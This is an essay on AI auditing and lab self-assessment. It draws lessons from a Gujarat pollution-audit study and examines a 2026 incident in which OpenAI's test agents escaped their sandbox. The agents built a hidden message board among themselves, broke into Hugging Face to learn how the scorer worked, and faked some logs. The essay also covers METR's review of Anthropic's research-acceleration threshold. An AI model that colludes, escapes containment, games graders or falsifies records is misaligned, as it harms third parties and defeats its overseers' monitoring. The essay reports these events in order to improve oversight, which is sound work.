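Professional qualifications do not cancel out a bad incentive, and this is the finding that should transfer best to AI auditing. Gujarat's auditors had degrees, licences and a limit on how long they could serve one client, and most of them still misreported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sensibly recommends accrediting AI auditors, but Gujarat is a warning against relying on accreditation alone. The paper also calls for standard terms that prevent labs from shopping for a favourable auditor, a body that checks the auditors themselves, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company they examine.

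Who pays the examiner and who chooses it are separate problems. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, refuses payment for its checks, but a lab can still decide whether to give it access. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on auditors that the labs hire, which is the arrangement Gujarat's reform removed. Random assignment would be harder to copy exactly because there are only a few labs and not many evaluators able to examine them, but an outside body could still choose the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as one surely would at a frontier lab.

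Somebody would also have to fund the central pool. In Gujarat the researchers raised the money for two years, which shows that the method can work but not that anyone will keep funding it. The obvious option is a levy on all the labs. The labs would still be paying, but no lab could reward an examiner for a lenient report or punish one for a harsh report.

Governments have rarely taken the choice of auditor away from the examined party. After the financial crisis, the US Congress told the markets regulator, the SEC, to study a system that would assign agencies to rate securities built from pools of loans, so that sellers could not pick their own. The SEC reported in December 2012 and, according to the law firm Orrick, recommended a roundtable as the next step. Even Italy partly reversed its reform in 2019, when, Vannutelli notes, large municipalities regained the power to appoint the head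 of their audit committees.

The repeat measurement is the hardest part of the Gujarat study to reproduce for AI. Particulate matter has an agreed unit, milligrams per cubic metre, and a legal limit. When a college measured the same chimney ten days after the auditor and got twice the reading, something was wrong with the audit. The danger of an AI model has no such unit or limit. Suppose one team reports that a model gives little help with a cyberattack, and a second team, with another month and better tools, gets a lot of help from it. The first team may have been lenient, short of time, or less skilled, and no one could tell which from the score alone. Even if both teams agreed on the score, they could still disagree about whether it was too high.

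Without a true reading to compare against, nobody can pay evaluators for accuracy as the Gujarat reform did, and it is much harder to tell which of them are lenient. Four decades after S&P's switch, researchers were still disputing whether its higher ratings were inflated, even though they had records of which companies had defaulted.

The lack of a unit probably makes the conflict of interest worse, because judgement leaves more room for bias than measurement does. Audits of carbon offsets, which companies buy to compensate for their emissions, also rely on judgement. Cynthia Giles, a former US Environmental Protection Agency official, counted more than 100 judgements by auditors in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). She and Cary Coglianese, a law professor, blame auditors' failures on economic incentives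 and "an unconscious bias" towards the client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025).

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Verra, which certifies many of the projects, objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that out of 2,485 projects, the researchers picked 95 they already knew had overstated their credits. The objection is fair, because a sample of known failures can show that auditors missed things, but not how often they do or whether the fee was the cause.

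AI models create two further difficulties. They change quickly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A model may also have evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, and behave differently as a result. Plants in Gujarat could similarly run their filters harder on the day of an audit because they knew the date in advance, which is one reason the colleges came unannounced. But an unannounced test does not solve the problem if a model recognises tests by their content.

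Some of the method would still work. A second team that the lab did not choose could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model with the same instructions. This would catch results that were invented or never properly collected, which were most of the problem in Gujarat. But if a test was too easy, both teams would get the same reassuring score, and the rerun would not reveal the flaw.

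## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, as part of its self-assessment, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack into software. It ran the models as agents, which work through a long task by themselves, and meant to keep each agent isolated from the others and from the internet. Instead, hundreds of agents began cooperating, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for a way to get a passing score on tasks that many of them could not solve.

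According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private code and some private data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its safeguards switched off. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models it hosts for the public.

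### What OpenAI knew before the breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company "had tested and validated" the isolated environment, known as a sandbox, and concluded that it was secure. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks, because a test with the filters on would not show what the models could do. That is a sensible way to measure ability, but with the filters off, safety depends heavily on the sandbox.

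Another possible protection was monitoring by automated systems that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI used this monitoring on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests.

The sandbox had been leaking for weeks. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in an internal service that supplied them with software, which turned it into a message board. OpenAI's staff noticed parts of what was going on several times:

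| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
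| 5 July | Agents had crashed the internal service after taking administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network | Staff stopped the tests and, a day later, connected the activity to Hugging Face |

The responders on 27 June evidently understood that agents were using a message board, but the leaders of the next response, eight days later, did not know the board existed. They correctly treated the outage as a security fault, and on 6 July they told the software's developer about the flaw the agents had used. They did not ask why agents that were supposed to be working alone had been cooperating. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

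### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion first and stopped it. Most of it took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had reported it to law enforcement. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face did not yet know whose models they were.

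On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data. It apparently did not know that its own agents had carried out the attack.

Two days later, an alert about a different target, OpenAI's own network, led OpenAI to the answer. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, this was five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

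Hugging Face's credentials were first stolen on 11 July. OpenAI took eight days to notice that something was wrong, but then only about two days to investigate and tell the public.

At a media event on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident, according to Fortune. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added seven bullet points to its original post and disclosed in them that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face published a report the same day, which Fortune put at 23 pages. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* describes the pressure on OpenAI to release more.

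OpenAI's full report, published on 26 August, included the observation from late May and the advice on 27 June not to stop the test. Neither had appeared in the July posts, so anyone who relied on those posts would have thought the trouble began in July. However, five weeks is not long to reconstruct what more than a thousand agents did, and a company that rushes out an explanation may get it wrong.

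### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI withdrew the research model from use, and on 25 July it stopped training it entirely. It also paused some training of models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It isolated its sandboxes more strictly and extended its monitors to all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

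OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had broken through the new protections and reached the internet, and that a review had found other unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. It paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it said it would not release the newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised.

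### The staff warnings

The next day, 29 September, a New York Times investigation suggested that OpenAI's leaders had been less receptive to such concerns earlier in the year. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no new security measures.

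Outside security researchers told The New York Times much the same about their dealings with the company. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems in July and reported it. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company is committed to safety and takes every concern seriously. He said staff have internal channels for raising safety issues and that OpenAI acted immediately on the flaws outsiders reported. He conceded "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development. In the newspaper's account, he did not dispute that the executives answered the emails as described.

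The newspaper's account warrants caution because the employees are anonymous and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses. Large companies also receive many internal warnings, and the ones that reach the press are those that turn out to be right. But the reporters saw messages written before the breach, so hindsight cannot have shaped them. The employees also complained about monitoring during tests, and OpenAI later admitted that its monitors had not been running during testing.

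### What outside investigators could see

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let the evaluation group METR investigate the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's report.

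OpenAI gave the researchers very good access: about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. At first it provided only about 285 of the records. When the researchers pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied the rest, which led them to revise their findings substantially. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

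Wijk and colleagues also disagree with OpenAI about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had cheated. In its August summary, OpenAI accepts that many agents carried on long after they had the answer, but still lists looking up solutions as a primary cause. The distinction matters because a system that tries to deceive its examiner is harder to test than one that only copies answers.

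The two reports disagree more about whether the agents succeeded in falsifying the evidence. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the records they examined contained actions that the agents had successfully faked, though only in small trials. Some of the difference may be due to how each report defines a log. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the discrepancy. Still, this is an example of outsiders examining a lab's evidence and reaching a less favorable conclusion than the lab did, which Clegg did not provide in Amsterdam.

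OpenAI set the dates for METR's examination, 26 June to 13 July, and the two agreed on seven questions about the agents. METR was not allowed to examine the events in May, OpenAI's handling of the warnings, the quality of its safeguards or its plans for fixing them. It could therefore explain in detail what the agents had done, but not judge the managers' conduct.

OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where its report notes otherwise. But its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Refusing a fee does not remove that pressure, because METR still needs the labs to invite it.

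There was too much material for three people to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers caught the model making mistakes and describing the attackers' conduct too charitably. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

On 25 September, after METR had examined the incident, a separate group of engineers and researchers published an independent report on it. According to The New York Times, the report described agents trying to send messages to Anthropic's Claude and using other AI models to get past a website's protections against bots.

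The breach also led to a class action and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. These matter for outside checking mainly because courts and regulators can demand documents. METR could ask for more data, and OpenAI was generous with it, but OpenAI could have refused. If executives' exact replies to the worried employees become known, it will probably be through legal proceedings, as with Meta's internal survey of young teenagers.

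### Three ways to fail

A company can get its own safety wrong in three ways, each with a different remedy. If nobody looks for a danger, more imaginative testing helps. If staff see a danger but managers discount it, someone without a stake in the schedule needs to hear about it. If the company knows about a danger and keeps quiet, there must be a duty to disclose it, or people who are free to publish without the company's consent.

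OpenAI seems not to have looked at first. It had designed its tests on the assumption that agents on separate tasks would stay separate, and the agents broke out by finding previously unknown software flaws. The risk is easier to see in hindsight. Hugging Face did not know about the flaws in its own systems either, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other computers.

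That explanation doesn't work from late May onward, because by then people inside OpenAI had seen agents communicating and getting online without permission. By far the strongest evidence is that OpenAI saw the danger and discounted it, and most of that evidence comes from OpenAI. On 27 June responders knew that agents in a hacking test were misusing an internal service to communicate, and on-call staff advised letting the test continue. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

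The emails may be a more serious example. The on-call staff made a quick decision with limited information, whereas the executives, if the newspaper's account is right, had time to consider a specific warning and put the release date first. But the employees may have been warning about poor monitoring in general, without foreseeing anything like an escape.

There is little evidence that OpenAI concealed the breach, since it went public a day after making the connection. It is less clear whether it concealed earlier episodes. Some of its staff knew in May that agents had reached the internet, and by 5 July responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, but the public heard about neither until after the breach. Companies do not usually announce security problems that seem to have hurt nobody else, and OpenAI's leaders may not have grasped what these episodes meant. But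 the episodes were early evidence of what the models could do, and other labs and potential victims would have wanted to know about them, whether or not state laws required OpenAI to report them. On 26 May, agents had used strangers' exposed credentials to post material on Hugging Face. If anyone at OpenAI knew that at the time, the company could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in.

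### What an outside examiner would have changed

Testing before release would probably not have prevented the breach. The model that did most of the damage was never going to be released, and the damage happened during testing. OpenAI noted in its first post that the UK's AI Security Institute had already evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it could sustain long, complicated cyber operations. But this evaluation of the model's abilities did not show whether OpenAI's sandbox could contain it.

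A conventional audit might not have helped much either. If the standard required OpenAI to test its sandbox before using it, the auditor would have found that OpenAI had done so and signed a clean opinion. A better standard would have required monitors on every test of a dangerous capability, but someone would have had to foresee the need for them, as two OpenAI employees apparently did.

An evaluator embedded in the company, with access to its security alerts, would have had the best chance. They could have connected the sightings in May with the alert on 27 June, and worried employees would have had someone else to tell. The release date would have mattered less to someone whose employer was not trying to meet it. But OpenAI's own responders saw the June evidence and misjudged it, and an outsider might have done the same. An evaluator who judged it correctly would still have needed the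 power to stop the test, or at least to alert someone who could. Anthropic's embedded evaluators will not even have the power to stop a release.

The breach strengthens the case for outside scrutiny. Nobody independent has publicly assessed why OpenAI's managers missed the warnings, because METR agreed not to ask. METR also didn't assess the repairs that OpenAI described in August, which had failed by late September. An examiner with a wider remit might have found the weakness before the model did.

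The case still does not prove that self-assessment cannot work. It is a single incident, chosen because it went wrong, and there is no similar lab with outside examiners to compare it with. Much of it was a failure of computer security, which companies with excellent auditors also suffer. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and nearly everything known about the missed signals in May and June comes from its own report. That report includes the advice of 27 June, which a company intent on making itself look good would have left out.

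OpenAI also assessed itself in September, when its researchers raised security concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and its leaders withheld the model at considerable commercial cost. But by then the company had been through two months of public scrutiny, a lawsuit and a federal inquiry. When employees raised similar concerns in the spring, with nobody outside the company watching, OpenAI kept to its release schedule.

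## METR's check of Anthropic's own risk report

Part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, the group that investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, read a private version of the report, spent eleven weeks studying the data behind it and published its own findings on 5 November. Outsiders rarely come this close to rechecking a lab's assessment of itself. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but thought the company might already have crossed a threshold it had publicly said it had not reached.

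### The threshold

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build the next ones. Each better model speeds up the research, so its successor arrives sooner and people have less time to check each model before it helps build the next. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point, but Claude's share of the work is growing fast. By August, Claude could do most of a task from a brief instruction, with a person overseeing it, in 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from below 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

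Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, therefore has a threshold for the speed of research. SiliconANGLE quotes the August definition as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic crosses the threshold when it makes two years of progress in one. METR calls this an early warning threshold, which seems right, because a doubling does no harm by itself. Crossing it is meant to show that stronger safeguards need to be ready.

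Anthropic lists those safeguards in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It expects to have completed most of them by the time its models can "dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. They include research projects on extreme security, automated systems that attack Anthropic's own defences and investigate misuse, and regular audits of how its models behave. Anthropic also wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage by people or other AI systems. The list does not include a pause in training. The targets are closer to intentions than rules, because Anthropic says only that it "hopes and expects" to meet them.

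Anthropic sets its own threshold for automated research and can change it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold among the changes since the previous report, so the company revised the standard in the same document it used to assess itself against that standard. The revision may well have been an improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the new wording harder to parse but fine, though he still thinks labs should need much stronger reasons to change such rules, particularly when they are about to reach a threshold.

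### A close call, described in three ways

The public and private versions of the August report gave noticeably different impressions of how near the threshold was. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes from both:

| | How large was the speed-up? | How sure was the writer? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Less confident than before that it was under 2 |
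| Anthropic's private report | Just below 2, as a central estimate | The estimate was more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's review | "Roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two" | Plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold |

Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, according to Brinsa. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the same number. The figure comes from a single indicator, so it does not establish that Anthropic's overall speed-up was 1.97. But if that indicator was right, Anthropic was making as much progress in a year as it would have made in 23.6 months at its old rate, about eleven days short of the 24-month threshold.

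Anthropic's public statement was true according to its own best estimate, and the company admitted it was less confident than before. But "not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both 1.2 and 1.97, which call for very different amounts of preparation. Someone who relied on the public version could easily have thought there was plenty of time.

Anthropic and METR disagreed only slightly over the number. There was a larger difference between what Anthropic wrote privately and what it published. Its staff seem to have marked their own homework fairly, since they recorded that they might be over the threshold, but the company then gave the public a more reassuring version. Trade secrets may explain why it left out exact figures, but not why it left out the sentence about plausibly exceeding 2, which would not have helped a competitor.

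A figure of 1.97 against a limit of 2 also resembles the readings of factory auditors in Gujarat, which bunched just inside the legal limit. But one figure cannot show bunching, and unlike those auditors, Anthropic had disclosed in writing, to METR, that the true figure might be over the limit.

### Where METR agreed with Anthropic

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR first agrees with Anthropic on the most important point, that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. The date matters because Anthropic's risk reports cover events only up to about a month before publication. METR's assessment included Model 2, which Anthropic had built for internal use and did not plan to release.

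METR's outside review counts against a strong form of Clegg's claim. METR had good access, took no fee and had criticised Anthropic before, and it reached the same overall conclusion as the company after examining its reasoning. If labs routinely called dangerous models safe, this review was a fairly good opportunity to catch one doing it.

METR had been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was too small, poorly framed and too coarse in its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the research alone. Six months later, METR found that roughly this had happened.

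A company can be candid about the problems it knows of and still miss others. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, some of which it had not noticed for a while. Mowshowitz points out that in one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic found this only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to go back and look.

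### How METR measured the speed-up

Alongside its review, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff numbers, surveys, and records of how much code people and AI agents were writing. Anthropic declined a few requests for information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics for the same reason. METR still got more information than it had expected.

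METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. It mostly recalculated from Anthropic's measurements, whereas in the Gujarat repeat measurements a second team took new samples from the same chimney. METR did receive sample tasks and answers, so it could look for obvious problems, but if Anthropic had consistently scored a model too high or too low, METR might well have repeated the error in its own estimate.

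The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed. The index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. This helps because any single test becomes less useful for comparing models once they get nearly full marks. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that unreleased models counted too. It then compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025.

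Since that month, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as fixing a known bug.

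Unreleased models made a difference to METR's figure. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for a model called Haiku 5.5. METR said its own figure was higher because it had data from newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had finished training three models that it had not released, one in July, another in August and September, and the latest in September and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. So people who can study only released models will tend to notice a change of pace late, however skilled they are. This is a strong argument for giving outside examiners access to what a lab is using internally.

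METR, which had Anthropic's figures for many areas of training, was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Computing power was the obvious alternative explanation, because labs improve their models partly by training them with more of it. But Anthropic was already adding computing power before October 2025, and steady growth would explain steady progress. To explain a doubling in the pace of progress, that growth would have had to speed up at about the right time and by enough.

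METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was much less sure of this, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now tried many more.

### What a doubled rate means

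If Anthropic improves its models twice as fast as before, it makes what used to be a year's progress every six months. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's own comparison, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. The table converts METR's various estimates into months:

| Rate compared with before | Source of the figure | Months of old progress in one year |
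|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest result from METR's alternative methods | 13 |
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not have surprised METR | 16 |
| 1.5 | Bottom of the 95% interval | 18 |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate from the index | 23 |
| 2 | Anthropic's threshold | 24 |
| 2.8 | Top of the 95% interval | 34 |
| 3 | High figure that would not have surprised METR | 36 |

At the higher rates, any outside check goes out of date sooner. METR published its verdict on the models of 15 July on 5 November, nearly four months later. At double speed, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months, and it had finished training two more models. METR's agreement that the July models were low-risk is useful evidence, but it tells us little about the models Anthropic was using when the verdict appeared.

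Whether Anthropic would reach the threshold also depends on its exact wording. A doubled rate produces 12 extra months of progress a year. If AI is responsible for 80% of them, it contributes 9.6 months, and the other 2.4 come from sources such as hiring. Counting only AI's contribution, Anthropic would be making 21.6 months of progress a year, a factor of 1.8, and would still be below the threshold of 2, but it would reach the threshold if the overall pace counted. Anthropic's published definition appears to mean the overall pace, but the company wrote the definition and would normally interpret it too.

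### How solid the estimate is

Most of the METR team who worked on the assessment thought the rate had about doubled, but some did not, and METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic's researchers had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

The 95% interval also understates the real uncertainty, because it covers error in each model's score but not METR's choices about which models to include and how to analyse them. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer in the index, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

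The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different route, according to 80,000 Hours. One of Anthropic's models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and large runs often produce a one-off jump. If Mythos was such a jump, the trend in the scores is less steep than it looks. This is a good objection, because a single jump doesn't show how fast the next model will arrive, but Brinsa notes that the later models made a lasting change of pace look more likely. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had let it publish.

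The index has other weaknesses. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. But Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index, about a month's progress, while scores on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers rose from 50.3% to 62.8%. The index may have missed the kind of improvement here that matters most for speeding up research.

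Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect than METR found. In informal Slack polls, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave the polls very little weight. People answered with a quick click, and someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run.

There is good evidence of a speed-up, but not that it is exactly 2. METR was therefore right to say only that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Given the same uncertainty, Anthropic should not have told the public, without giving a range, that the models had not crossed it.

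### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic, like OpenAI, could redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, METR wrote, readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

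METR's one protection was the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It used this right fully and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than silent deletion because readers at least know where the gaps are, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

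Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, gave a fuller explanation in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. "I think we made the right call", he wrote, though Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

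The safety reason for the cuts is plausible. If one way of using AI agents doubles the pace of research, a detailed public account of it would probably help every other lab double its pace too. But there is also a commercial reason to remove the same pages, so outsiders cannot tell which reason decided a borderline case. A neutral third party, such as a government office with security clearance, could have read the full report and judged whether each cut was necessary.

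The redactions apparently did not hide evidence that undermined METR's conclusion. According to 80,000 Hours, METR said the redacted material made it take the doubling more seriously. It is also unclear whether Anthropic stood to gain or lose from reporting the doubling. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might be delighted to hear that it was improving its products twice as fast, but the same news is alarming to someone worried about safety. The case therefore doesn't fit well with the idea that a lab conceals whatever makes it look bad.

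Anthropic's most serious redaction was METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks to AI progress. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would significantly hold back progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Governments deciding whether to act would want to examine METR's reasoning closely.

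Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this kind of problem six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that auditors can't just certify that a lab is safe, because the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods. Researchers therefore need to see the evidence, argue about it and work out what the standards should be. Cotra adds that a trustworthy verdict published without the evidence might reassure the public for a while, but would not help anyone learn how to make later assessments.

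### Who METR depends on

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the labs for its evaluations. It discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which in practice means free use of their models. On this project it used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data. Free use is a benefit, but a much smaller one than a fee METR relied on to operate, and Anthropic could not have cut METR's income in response to a harsh review.

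However, Anthropic's managers wanted this check, and the company chose METR to do it. It could have picked a less strict reviewer or none at all. McCandlish said that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose the company's board, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

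Anthropic's terms also varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, without the data and interviews METR had for its study of research speed, which Anthropic cut heavily. The difference is understandable, since a reviewer who sees little has few secrets to reveal, but it means that better access does not automatically give the public more information.

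### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from its next models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in its current models. So it did not concede that METR was right about July, or that Anthropic's own August report had been wrong. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic did not say in the filing what it would do, only that it was evaluating the implications.

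When Anthropic updated its roadmap on 19 October, it had finished building its automated system for attacking its own defences and had largely completed its security prototypes. But its central monitoring of AI development and its automated investigations of attacks had a target date of 1 January 2027, seven weeks after the filing. Anthropic may finish them early, but it had planned for a threshold that it thought could arrive "as soon as early 2027", and it reached that threshold sooner.

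This sequence counts against Clegg's view that voluntary action by labs will not work. No law required Anthropic to invite METR, but it did, and METR published an unwelcome finding. Within a week, Anthropic had publicly acknowledged meeting its own threshold. Mowshowitz had predicted in August that a lab that crossed a threshold without apparent harm would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it, but Anthropic has so far done neither.

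But METR may deserve only part of the credit. McCandlish had already promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy. Companies can also face heavy legal penalties for misleading investors in a share offering, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to insist on plain disclosure after METR's findings became public. If they did, Clegg could reasonably cite this as support for binding transparency standards, because the law gave Anthropic a reason to admit what a voluntary check had found.

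### Evaluators inside the company

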